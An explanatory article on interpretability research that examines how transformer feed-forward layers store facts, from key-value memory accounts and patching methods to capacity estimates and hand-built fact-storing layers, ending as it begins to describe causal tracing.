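# Locating facts and interpretable features in the feed-forward layers of transformers

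## What a feed-forward layer does and what it means to locate a fact in it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It can complete many factual sentences. For example, after "The Space Needle is in the city of", it gives "Seattle" a high probability. The network contains billions of numerical weights, and for each text it computes many intermediate values, called activations. Nobody entered the fact about the Space Needle by hand, and the network has no table in which to look it up. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have tried to find which weights and activations carry a given fact.

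Much of the search for facts and interpretable features has focused on feed-forward layers, which many papers call MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), partly because of their size. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) reported that these layers contain two-thirds of the parameters of a typical transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. They also proposed that the layers work as a memory, in which each hidden unit pairs a pattern with a response.

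### From the prompt to "Seattle"

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses the example prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". This splits into nine tokens, one for each word except "Needle", which becomes "Need" and "le". The model replaces each token with a vector called its embedding. In the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, that vector has 1,600 entries.

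From then on the model keeps one running vector at each of the nine positions, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ as a sum of three terms:

$$h_i^{(l)} = a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)}$$

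Here $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ the contribution of an attention layer and $m$ the contribution of a feed-forward layer. Since layers only add, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers wrote. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers exchange information through it.

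Attention can copy information to a token's position from earlier tokens, but never from later ones. The position "of" can therefore receive information from "le" or "city", but the vector at "Need" can't contain anything about "le". The model first has access to the whole name at "le", the fourth token. It makes its prediction at "of", where the vector starts as the embedding of a common preposition, so any information about the Space Needle must reach that position through attention.

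A feed-forward layer transforms the vector at each of the nine positions separately, using the same weights, and adds each result back at the same position. Because it has no access to other positions, it can only link the Space Needle to Seattle at the subject's own tokens or at a later position to which attention has already moved information about the subject.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "of" by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The product gives every token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In Hase and colleagues' example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When they added random noise to the embeddings of the four subject tokens, the probability fell to 0.001, so the words "is in the city of" do very little on their own to indicate Seattle.

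This outline still holds for current systems. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Google's Gemma 4 models as transformers of the same decoder-only type, in which each position draws only on earlier ones. But some current models have a different feed-forward part. In a mixture-of-experts model, many smaller networks ("experts") replace the single feed-forward layer, and only a few of them run for each token. One Gemma 4 model activates 3.8 billion of its 26 billion parameters at a time. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 93 layers and uses 16 of 896 experts, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The weights that carry a fact may then be in an expert that runs only for some tokens, which is a complication that doesn't arise in GPT-2.

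### The layer as an equation

In its plain form, a feed-forward layer is two matrices with a nonlinear function between them:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual-stream vector at one position, after a normalization step that fixes its scale. $W_{\text{in}}$ expands it, typically to four times as many entries. The function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately; the simplest choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. $W_{\text{out}}$ then projects the result back to the original width. The equation omits the constant bias terms that some models add. Without $\sigma$, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the layer could not respond to a pattern only when it is present.

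Current models mostly use a gated form, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested in several versions:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{in}}\,x)\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In SwiGLU, $\sigma$ is the Swish function, $z/(1+e^{-z})$, a smooth curve much like ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. The third matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to compare models of equal size. After 524,288 training steps, SwiGLU reached a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.636, against 1.677 for ReLU. The gain is modest, and Shazeer offered no explanation for it beyond "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that nevertheless adopted SwiGLU.

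Later designers did not always keep Shazeer's smaller hidden width. *Deep Kernel Fusion for Transformers* (2026) gives the usual hidden width as 3.5 to 4 times that of the residual stream. For a stream of width $d$, the three matrices then have 10.5$d^2$ to 12$d^2$ weights per layer, compared with 8$d^2$ in the older design.

### Neurons, directions and the preferred basis

A neuron is one hidden unit of this layer. Writing the layer as a sum over its neurons shows what each one does:

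$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_i n_i(x)\,w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}, \qquad n_i(x)=\sigma\big(w_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}\cdot x\big)\,\big(w_{\text{in}}^{(i)}\cdot x\big)$$

Each neuron has reading weights, which determine how strongly it activates on $x$, and writing weights, a fixed vector that it scales by that activation and adds to the residual stream. In the plain layer, the reading weights are a single vector and the activation $n_i(x)$ is $\sigma(w_{\text{in}}^{(i)}\cdot x)$. In the gated layer, each neuron has two reading vectors, as Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) describe for Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model used in many recent experiments, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in all.

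With ReLU, a neuron either adds a positive multiple of its writing vector or adds nothing. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a gated neuron can also subtract a multiple of it, because the activation is strongly negative when $x$ aligns strongly with the gate vector and points against the other reading vector. The same neuron could raise the score of "Seattle" in one context and lower it in another. All 12 models they studied, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, have gated layers, so describing neurons as either on or off fits none of them well.

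Interpretability researchers also work with directions, which are vectors in activation space whose strength may represent a concept. A direction is usually a mixture of many neurons or coordinates. Whether a single coordinate is worth examining depends on where in the model it lies. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues say that part of a model has a privileged basis when something in the architecture encourages meaningful features to line up with individual coordinates. A feed-forward layer has a privileged basis in its hidden activations but not in its output.

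Because of the nonlinearity, changing the axes of the hidden space changes the network. Suppose two ReLU neurons receive the inputs (3, −3). Applying ReLU gives (3, 0), and then rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives about (2.1, 2.1). Rotating first gives about (4.2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged.

By contrast, the architecture gives no particular meaning to an individual entry of a layer's output, such as the 700th. For any rotation $Q$, we can replace $W_{\text{out}}$ with $QW_{\text{out}}$, do the same to everything else that writes to the residual stream, and replace every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream with $WQ^{\top}$. Because $WQ^{\top}Qx = Wx$, each neuron activates exactly as before and the predictions stay the same, even though the numbers in the stream change. This argument assumes a normalization step that treats all axes alike.

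This argument holds only in part for trained models. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer took extreme values, which would be unexpected if the axes were arbitrary. Yet when they rotated a trained model in the way just described, its loss barely changed. They tentatively attribute the extreme values to Adam, the training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate.

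In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for circuits, which are small sets of model parts that account for a behaviour. For subject-verb agreement, circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. A preferred basis makes neurons reasonable candidates for study, but it does not guarantee that each one represents a single thing. In 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found most neurons hard to interpret.

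### Facts as triples, and the tools for finding them

Meng and colleagues write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). They give the model a prompt containing the subject and relation, and test whether it supplies the object. This format lets researchers swap the subject, reword the relation or substitute a false object while holding the rest fixed. Supplying the right object is narrower than knowing the fact in the ordinary sense, because a model may complete one wording correctly and fail on another.

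The logit lens (2020) is the tool that disturbs the model least. It multiplies an internal vector by the unembedding matrix, as though that vector had come from the last layer. For example, applying it to the residual stream at "of" halfway through the model shows how high "Seattle" already ranks. Applying it to a neuron's writing weights lists the tokens that the neuron promotes. The method assumes that the middle layers represent information in the same way as the last layer, which is often false. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave implausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposes a refinement that learns a separate correction for each layer. Avrahamy and colleagues limited their main tests on Llama-3.1-8B to layers 18 and 22 because the residual stream there is closer to the output vocabulary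 than it is in early layers.

Ablation replaces an activation with zero or with its average over many texts. One might zero the output of a feed-forward layer at "le" and check whether the probability of "Seattle" drops. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly better justified, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Both methods can remove more than the fact. The activations also reflect that the sentence is in English and that it states a location, and losing any of this information may make the answer worse.

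Activation patching is more selective because it copies in an activation from another run of the model. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs "The Louvre is in", saves a feed-forward output, inserts it into a run of "The Colosseum is in" and measures how far the prediction shifts from "Rome" to "Paris". The difference between the two prompts determines what patching locates. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate where the model handles the language of the text, and patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" would locate where it chooses which attribute to give.

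### Four meanings of "located"

The statement that a fact is located in some layer or neuron can make at least four different claims.

| Claim | Typical test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable: the information can be read out here | Logit lens, or a probe (a small classifier that researchers train on activations) | A probe recovers "Seattle" from the vector at "le" |
| Needed: the computation depends on this part | Ablation, or patching from a corrupted run into a clean one | Without the layer's output, "Seattle" becomes unlikely |
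| Sufficient: activating this part is enough | Patching from a clean run into a corrupted one | The clean output brings "Seattle" back although the subject is still noisy |
| Editable: changing these weights changes the fact | Weight editing | After the change the model answers "Paris", in other wordings too |

The field's main methods test the claims in different rows of this table. Probes show what is readable, causal tracing (a form of patching that adds noise to the subject) shows what is sufficient, neuron ablation shows what is needed, and model editing shows what is editable. Two studies may seem to conflict about where a fact is stored only because they tested different claims.

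Readability is the weakest of the four. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, class it as a mere association. An earlier layer may have produced both the pattern the probe detects and the model's answer, by separate routes. Interventions support stronger conclusions, but only for the prompts and replacement values the experimenter tried. An ablation that destroys a behaviour does not show that the behaviour has only one location.

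A component can also be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit. Suppose component C fires only if A and B both do. Corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, so A is necessary, but restoring A alone in a corrupted run doesn't bring the behaviour back. If C instead fires when either A or B does, restoring A is enough, and corrupting A alone has no effect because B still makes C fire. Real models contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one study in which later components compensated for about 70% of what an ablation had removed, so a small drop after an ablation is poor evidence that the removed part contributed little.

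Restoring a clean activation can also be sufficient to recover the answer even if the fact isn't stored at that layer, because an activation from deep in the network already reflects the computation of earlier layers. In the extreme case, restoring the last layer's vector at the token "of" always brings back "Seattle", wherever in the network the model retrieved the city.

A successful edit does not show that the altered weights held the fact, because an edit can override a fact from somewhere else. Hase and colleagues found that the layers where causal tracing placed a fact in GPT-J, an open model of 2021, did not predict the layers where an edit would succeed. In the specially trained models of *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), units whose writing weights decoded to a nameable token were, if anything, worse places for a contained edit. Rare, sharp firing predicted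 which units could be edited cleanly.

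## Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

### The layer as a weighted sum

The proposal that a feed-forward layer works as a memory began with a comparison of two equations. In 2015, Sukhbaatar and colleagues had described the neural memory, a network component that stores pairs of vectors, each with a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Given an input $x$, it takes the dot product of $x$ with each key, turns these matches into weights with softmax, and returns the weighted average of the values:

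$$\mathrm{MN}(x)=\sum_i \mathrm{softmax}(x\cdot k)_i\,v_i$$

Geva and colleagues set this beside the plain feed-forward layer, written as a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

The key $k_i$ is now a neuron's reading weights, and the value $v_i$ is its writing weights. Only the weighting function differs. Softmax weights add up to one, so a strong match with one key lowers the weights of all the others. ReLU treats each neuron separately, so a layer can add hundreds of values at once, or none.

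A toy layer with three neurons shows the arithmetic. Suppose the vector at the end of "Space Needle" is $x=(2,1,-1)$, and the three entries of the layer's output are the scores of "Paris", "Portland" and "Seattle".

| Neuron | Key | Match with $x$ | After ReLU | Value (Paris, Portland, Seattle) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (4, 0, 3) | (4, 0, 3) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 | (0, 3, 2) | (0, 6, 4) |
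| 3 | (0, 1, 2) | −1 | 0 | (0, 5, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (4, 6, 7), and softmax turns these scores into a probability of about 0.71 for "Seattle". Yet no neuron in the table has "Seattle" as its top token. Without neuron 1, the layer's top token would be "Portland", and without neuron 2 it would be "Paris".

The two equations resemble each other for any weights, even random ones, so experiments are needed to determine whether a trained layer stores anything recognizable.

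### What the keys and values of a trained model contain

Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer transformer with 247 million parameters, which Baevski and Auli had trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million tokens. Each layer had 4,096 neurons, for a total of 65,536. The researchers sampled ten neurons per layer, 160 in all, and computed each one's activation on every prefix of every training sentence. The sentence "I love dogs", for example, has the prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each sampled neuron, a graduate student in language processing read the 25 prefixes that activated it most and looked for patterns that recurred in at least three. The student labelled each pattern as shallow, such as a shared last word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

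The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and these patterns covered 65% to 80% of the prefixes. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9. One neuron in layer 1 activated on prefixes ending in "substitutes", whether the sentence was about football or artistic choices. From layer 10 upwards most patterns were semantic, and a neuron in layer 16 activated on sentences about television shows that shared little wording. Geva and colleagues also deleted single words from the strongest examples of 1,600 neurons. Deleting the last word changed the activation more than deleting the first. Deleting the last word had less effect in the upper layers, which fits the students' labels.

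The patterns found for a neuron often overlap, so the figure of 3.6 patterns per neuron doesn't mean that a typical neuron has 3.6 unrelated meanings. For one neuron in layer 5, the annotator listed both "ends with the word 'press'" and "related to the press or news". The annotators also had no control set, such as the top prefixes for a random direction. The method covers only the 25 strongest of some 100 million activations, so it doesn't show which inputs produce the much weaker activations that also add to the layer's output.

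To test the values, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to each neuron's writing weights and checked whether the top token matched the next word in the training example that activated the neuron most strongly. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the match rate rose, reaching as much as 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess from the vocabulary of about 268,000 words.

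A looser test gave more matches. It covered the 100 values that put the most probability on one token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of them, the top token was the next word in at least one of their neuron's 50 strongest examples. The clearest matches were stock phrases. For example, the top token of one value in layer 15 was "part", which was also the next word in 92% of its neuron's strongest examples, as in "owing in large part". This is a memory of common English phrasing, which is quite different from a fact triple.

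### Hundreds of neurons at a time

Geva and colleagues next ran 4,000 prefixes from held-out text through the model. A typical prefix activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000. In every layer, the output's top token differed from the top token of every value for at least about 68% of the prefixes.

This result counts against the idea that each fact has its own neuron. If one neuron linked the Space Needle to Seattle and determined the layer's output, "Seattle" would be the top token of both that neuron's value and the output. For at least two-thirds of the prefixes, the output's top token was supported by several values, as in the toy layer, but was not the top token of any value.

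The exceptions don't look like stored facts either. When at least one value agreed with the output, the target was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may "cache" very common patterns. But the prefixes came from ordinary text, where the next word is seldom the object of a fact, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a few facts have their own neurons. In the lower layers, a mismatch may also arise because the output vocabulary is a poor way to interpret the vectors there.

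The layers combined their outputs in a similar way. When a feed-forward layer changed the top token in the residual stream, the new top token was usually a third one, a kind of compromise, rather than the layer's own top token. Geva and colleagues conjectured that the layer was suppressing the previous top token, which let another candidate take its place.

### Promotion instead of veto

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, tested how the layers change the ranking and came to a different answer. They used the same WikiText-103 model and GPT-2. Their starting point is that when neuron $i$ adds $m_i v_i$ to the stream, where $m_i$ is its activation, it multiplies the unnormalized probability of each token $w$ by

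$$\exp(m_i\; e_w\cdot v_i)$$

where $e_w$ is the output embedding of $w$. The dot product $e_w\cdot v_i$ is fixed after training and gives the neuron's permanent ranking of the vocabulary, while $m_i$ depends on the input. In the toy layer, neuron 2 multiplies "Seattle" by $e^4$, or about 55, and "Portland" by $e^6$, or about 403.

The researchers examined the ten neurons that contributed most to each layer's output to see how tokens gain or lose first place. In GPT-2, when the model's final answer rose to first place, the highest score it received from any of these neurons averaged 8.5, and the mean score was 1.3. When a token lost first place, those figures were 4.0 and 0.1. The token mostly fell because others overtook it, and few neurons pushed it down. In the last few layers, however, a small group of neurons gave it strong negative scores.

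This finding comes from models with ReLU and GELU activations, which are never strongly negative. Gerstner and Schütze showed that a neuron in the gated layers of current models can also subtract its value, so promotion may describe these layers less completely.

The 2022 study also included a control, which the earlier annotation lacked. Annotators looked for shared concepts among the top 30 tokens of each of 160 values from the WikiText-103 model and 120 from GPT-2, and did the same for random vectors with matching statistics. They could assign 55.1% of the tokens to a concept in the WikiText-103 model, against 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 37% and 16%. For whole-layer outputs, excluding function words and punctuation, they could assign only 19.7% of the tokens in the WikiText-103 model and 11.8% in GPT-2. Single neurons are therefore easier to interpret than the layer's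 total output, but annotators still could not assign almost two-thirds of the top tokens in GPT-2 to any concept.

Geva and colleagues showed that some of these values affect the text a model generates. They picked ten GPT-2 neurons whose values promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed the neurons' activations at 3. On 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

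These neurons contain something closer to topics than to facts. For example, one GPT-2 value promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". Such a value can narrow down the next word, but something else has to determine which candidate the model predicts. Geva and colleagues note that values could also take on new meanings in combination, which inspecting one neuron at a time would miss.

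### One neuron or a pattern over all neurons

Meng and colleagues start from the same layer but divide it differently. They treat only the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ as the memory. The key is then the whole list of neuron activations that an input produces, and the value is the vector that the matrix returns for it. They point out that this differs from the per-neuron view. Their model is the linear associative memory, which Kohonen and Anderson proposed in 1972. If the columns of $K$ are the activation patterns of many subjects and the columns of $V$ are the outputs they should produce, then the memory is the matrix $W$ that solves

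$$WK\approx V$$

with the smallest squared error.

The toy layer can show the difference. Keep the three values as they are, and suppose that other subjects activate the same neurons in different proportions:

| Subject | Activations of neurons 1, 2, 3 | Scores (Paris, Portland, Seattle) | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 2, 0) | (4, 6, 7) | Seattle |
| Eiffel Tower | (3, 1, 0) | (12, 3, 11) | Paris |
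| Powell's Books | (1, 4, 0) | (4, 12, 11) | Portland |

Two neurons now hold three facts, and neither is dedicated to a single fact. Ablating neuron 1 changes the answers for both the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower to "Portland". If each neuron stored one fact, the same ablation would remove that fact and leave the rest intact. Sharing neurons also makes the answers less robust, since each correct answer leads by only one point and a small disturbance could reverse it. A matrix can return arbitrary outputs exactly for at most as many independent patterns as there are neurons. It can store more facts than that only because the correct token just needs the highest score, by any margin. Researchers call this overlapping storage superposition.

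Most methods for editing facts, including the rank-one edit of Meng and colleagues, are based on the distributed view. *SUIT* (2025) states the usual assumption that the activation pattern encodes the entity and the output encodes the relation and the attribute. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same least-squares model to language models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. These papers assume this structure to derive an edit, so the edit's success is only indirect evidence that training produced such a memory.

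Both views describe the same equation, so the only way to tell them apart is to look at how many neurons contribute to one fact in a trained model and how many facts share one neuron. In the WikiText-103 model, hundreds of neurons are active and the output usually matches none of their values, so the model looks much more like a distributed memory, with some common patterns stored in single neurons.

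### How many facts fit

The amount of knowledge a model holds is another reason to doubt that each neuron stores one fact. In *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues use a counting argument to explain the minimum number of bits needed to store a set of facts. If each of $|K|$ subjects can have any of $|V|$ answers, there are $|V|^{|K|}$ possible sets of facts, and specifying one takes $|K|\log_2|V|$ bits. Assigning one of 256 cities to each of 1,000 landmarks therefore takes 8,000 bits.

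Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how close transformers come to this limit. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and generated biographies from sentence templates. Because the facts are random, a model can't infer one from another and has to store them all. For a model with $P$ parameters trained on $N$ people, they define the capacity ratio as

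$$R=\frac{N\log_2\!\big(N_0/e^{p_1}\big)+N\log_2\!\big(S_0/e^{p_2}\big)}{P}$$

where $N_0$ is the number of possible names, $S_0$ the number of possible combinations of attributes, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ the model's loss on names and on attributes. A model that guesses attributes at random has $e^{p_2}=S_0$ and gets no credit for them. A model that knows them all has $p_2=0$ and gets $\log_2 S_0$, or about 47.6 bits per person.

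GPT-2-style models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, and never more than 2.3, when training presented each fact 1,000 times. Depth and width made little difference. With 100 presentations, the ratio fell to about 1. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits barely lowered the ratio, but rounding to 4 bits lowered it to 0.7. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less than an ordinary model of the same total size, although it used just 8.8% of its parameters for each token. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models and gives 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range.

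By a rough calculation, storing one fact per neuron would leave nearly all of a neuron's capacity unused. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream has 4,096 entries, so the three vectors of a gated neuron contain 12,288 weights. At the measured maximum of 2 bits per weight, they could hold about 24,600 bits, enough for the attributes of some 500 of the invented people. A single birth city, chosen from 200, takes fewer than 8 bits. Real models may store less than the maximum, and they may not spread knowledge evenly over their weights.

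The ratio measures how much a model stores, but not where. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed every feed-forward layer, the attention-only models still reached about 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times. Their total capacity shrank with their size, but attention layers can evidently store facts too. With only 100 presentations of each fact, removing the feed-forward layers lowered the ratio by a factor of more than 1.5, so these layers may matter most for facts that appear less often in training. In that setting, gated layers did somewhat worse than plain ones, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to less stable training.

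### Layers built by hand

Most of this research takes a trained model apart. A group at Stanford University instead tried to write down the weights of a fact-storing layer directly. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, say that a layer $g$ stores a fact if its output for the key has a larger dot product with the correct value than with any other:

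$$\langle g(k_i),v_{f(i)}\rangle>\langle g(k_i),v_j\rangle\quad\text{for all } j\neq f(i)$$

Here, a key is the vector that enters the layer for a subject, and a value is the vector that represents an answer. The function $f$ pairs each key with a value.

Their construction has two parts. An encoder turns each key into a short code, and a decoder expands the code into an output that ranks the right answer first. The encoder is easiest to follow when a key has one entry of 1, one entry of −1 and zeros elsewhere. Take a gated layer with three neurons, where each neuron's gate reads the matching entry of the input. For the key (1, −1, 0), ReLU leaves only neuron 1 active. Its other reading vector, say (0, −5, −7), has a dot product of 5 with this key. For the key (1, 0, −1), neuron 1 is again the only active one, and the dot product is 7. One neuron thus produces different values for different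 keys, and $d$ neurons can handle all $d(d-1)$ keys of this form.

For general keys, Dugan and colleagues choose the gate weights at random. The output is then linear in the other reading weights, so they can find those weights by solving a system of linear equations, one per key. A solution exists for almost any set of keys if there are at least as many unknown weights as keys. This construction outputs one number per key, and several copies side by side output the whole code.

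The decoder makes the construction economical. The layer doesn't have to output the value itself, only something that ranks it first, and sometimes the value would even be the wrong output. If one value is the vector $e$ and another is $2e$, then outputting $e$ gives them scores of 1 and 2 and selects the wrong one. Outputting $-e$ gives −1 and −2 and selects the right one. Dugan and colleagues therefore compute the output that separates each value best from its competitors, and compress these outputs with a random matrix. A classical result, the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, guarantees that a random compression nearly preserves dot products, so a code whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of values is enough. The full layer needs a number of parameters proportional to

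$$\rho^{-2}\,|K|\log|V|$$

where the decodability $\rho$ measures how well separated the values are. When they are well separated, this grows at the same rate as the minimum from the counting argument. With one neuron per fact, the number would instead grow with $d\,|K|$, where $d$ is the width of the stream.

On random facts, the built layers needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than an earlier construction published by Nichani and colleagues in 2024. Layers trained by gradient descent needed about 20 times fewer than the built layers. Training the encoder and the decoder separately reduced that gap to about a factor of 4.

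### The Hebbian construction

In 2026 members of the same group found a simpler recipe. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, fill both reading matrices, $A$ and $G$, with random numbers, so that the neurons' activations are $\phi(x)=Ax\odot Gx$. For each fact they multiply the value by the activation pattern of its key and add the result to the output matrix:

$$B=\sum_i v_{f(i)}\,\phi(k_i)^{\top}$$

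Memories of this type are known as Hebbian, because the weight between two units grows with their joint activity. For an input $x$, the layer then returns approximately

$$\sum_i v_{f(i)}\,\langle k_i,x\rangle^2$$

up to a constant factor. This is a sum of all stored values, each weighted by the squared similarity between its key and the input. If $x$ is one of the stored keys and all keys have length 1, the weight of the right value is 1. A key with a similarity of 0.1 contributes only 0.01, although many such contributions can add up. Garcia and colleagues call the right value's part the signal and the rest cross-talk. For $F$ facts, $m$ neurons and a stream of width $d$, with keys and values spread evenly in all directions, they prove that the correct answer leads by at least

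$$1-C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{m\,d}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The lead stays positive as long as $md$, which is proportional to the number of parameters, grows in step with $F\log F$. Crowded or overlapping keys and values raise the cost.

The reading weights in this layer are random, so no neuron detects anything in particular. Every neuron helps store every fact, and ablating one would slightly reduce every fact's lead. Garcia and colleagues remark that storage models with one fact per neuron scale worse than this. The best version of their construction, which fits the reading weights to the facts by least squares, still needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained layer.

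These constructions prove that a layer of the standard form can store far more facts than it has neurons. They also supply quantities to measure in other networks. One of these, the decodability $\rho$, predicted the size that a trained layer needed for a fixed set of facts, with an $R^2$ above 0.97, though these were isolated layers trained on random facts, not parts of a language model.

The encoder-decoder and Hebbian constructions can't show how a trained layer stores facts. They have very different weights but require parameters at the same rate as trained layers, so a matching rate doesn't identify the mechanism. The gap of 6 to 20 times suggests that training also finds something that neither construction captures. The rate covers only the number of parameters, and both constructions may also need slightly more precision per parameter as the number of facts grows.

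*MLPs are Hebbians* also contains a theorem that every feed-forward layer is exactly a Hebbian memory, once the memory corrects for correlations between neurons. The theorem is an algebraic identity, not a finding about trained models. It defines the stored values as the layer's existing outputs, $B\phi(x_i)$. Summing over the examples gives $B\hat\Sigma\hat\Sigma^{-1}\phi(x)$, where $\hat\Sigma$ is the matrix of those correlations, and this equals $B\phi(x)$ for any matrix $B$. The theorem would therefore hold even for a layer that stored exactly one fact per neuron.

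In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues report that to place a built layer in a transformer, they had to remove the residual connections and freeze parts of the attention layer. Otherwise, the model could bypass the built layer or memorize the facts elsewhere. Garcia and colleagues found that attention delivers a noisy copy of the key, so a layer is usable only when the correct answers outscore the alternatives by a clear margin. After these adjustments, one-layer transformers retrieved facts from built layers. But because the experiment blocked every other route, it doesn't show which route an ordinary model would take. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues list the storage of facts in pretrained models as an open question.

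### Facts in the embeddings

A transformer may store its facts entirely outside the feed-forward layer. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with between 2 and 16 relations per subject. They first proved that such a model can store the answers in the subject's embedding, with one block of numbers for each relation. The feed-forward layer then only has to select the block for the queried relation. The embedding needs a width proportional to $R\log N$, for $R$ relations and $N$ subjects. The total number of parameters is about the same as in a key-value memory, but most are in the embedding table.

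Gradient descent found a solution of this kind. After training, a linear map could read each attribute from the subject's embedding almost perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues then froze the model, drew a new set of random facts, and wrote them into the embeddings using the same linear maps. The unchanged feed-forward layer returned many of the new answers. A key-value memory would have failed because its weights would still have held the old facts.

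Where the models stored facts depended on which weights training could change. When Ravfogel and colleagues fixed the embeddings at random values, the models had to memorize the facts in their other weights. With 16 relations, these models needed embeddings at least 512 entries wide, compared with 128 when the embeddings were trained. The two kinds of model also made different errors when they were too small. With trained embeddings, 78% to 84% of the errors were answers to a different question about the right subject, such as a birthplace instead of an employer. Such errors were much rarer in models with fixed embeddings and similar accuracy. In one matched comparison, they made up 39% of the errors with fixed embeddings and 84% with trained ones.

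In a real language model, a name like "Space Needle" has several tokens, so no single embedding can contain its attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that an equivalent vector may form in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. They trained linear probes on five pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, and the probes read attributes best about 50% to 80% of the way through the network. When the subject was a person, the mean reciprocal rank of the correct answer (1 if it always comes first) rose from 0.44 at the input to 0.69 at the best layer. The layers in between must add or rearrange information about the subject. Early feed-forward layers could do this as key-value memories, while later ones select from the result. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes establish only a correlation. To find out which layers supply the attribute, researchers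 have to change the layers' activations and observe the answer.

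## Finding the layers that carry a fact by causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, the best-known experiment of this kind, to find which activations can restore a model's ability to recall a fact after the information about its subject has been corrupted. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The method does not examine weights, so it cannot show by itself which weights hold the fact.

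### Three runs of one prompt

The method passes the same prompt through the model three times.

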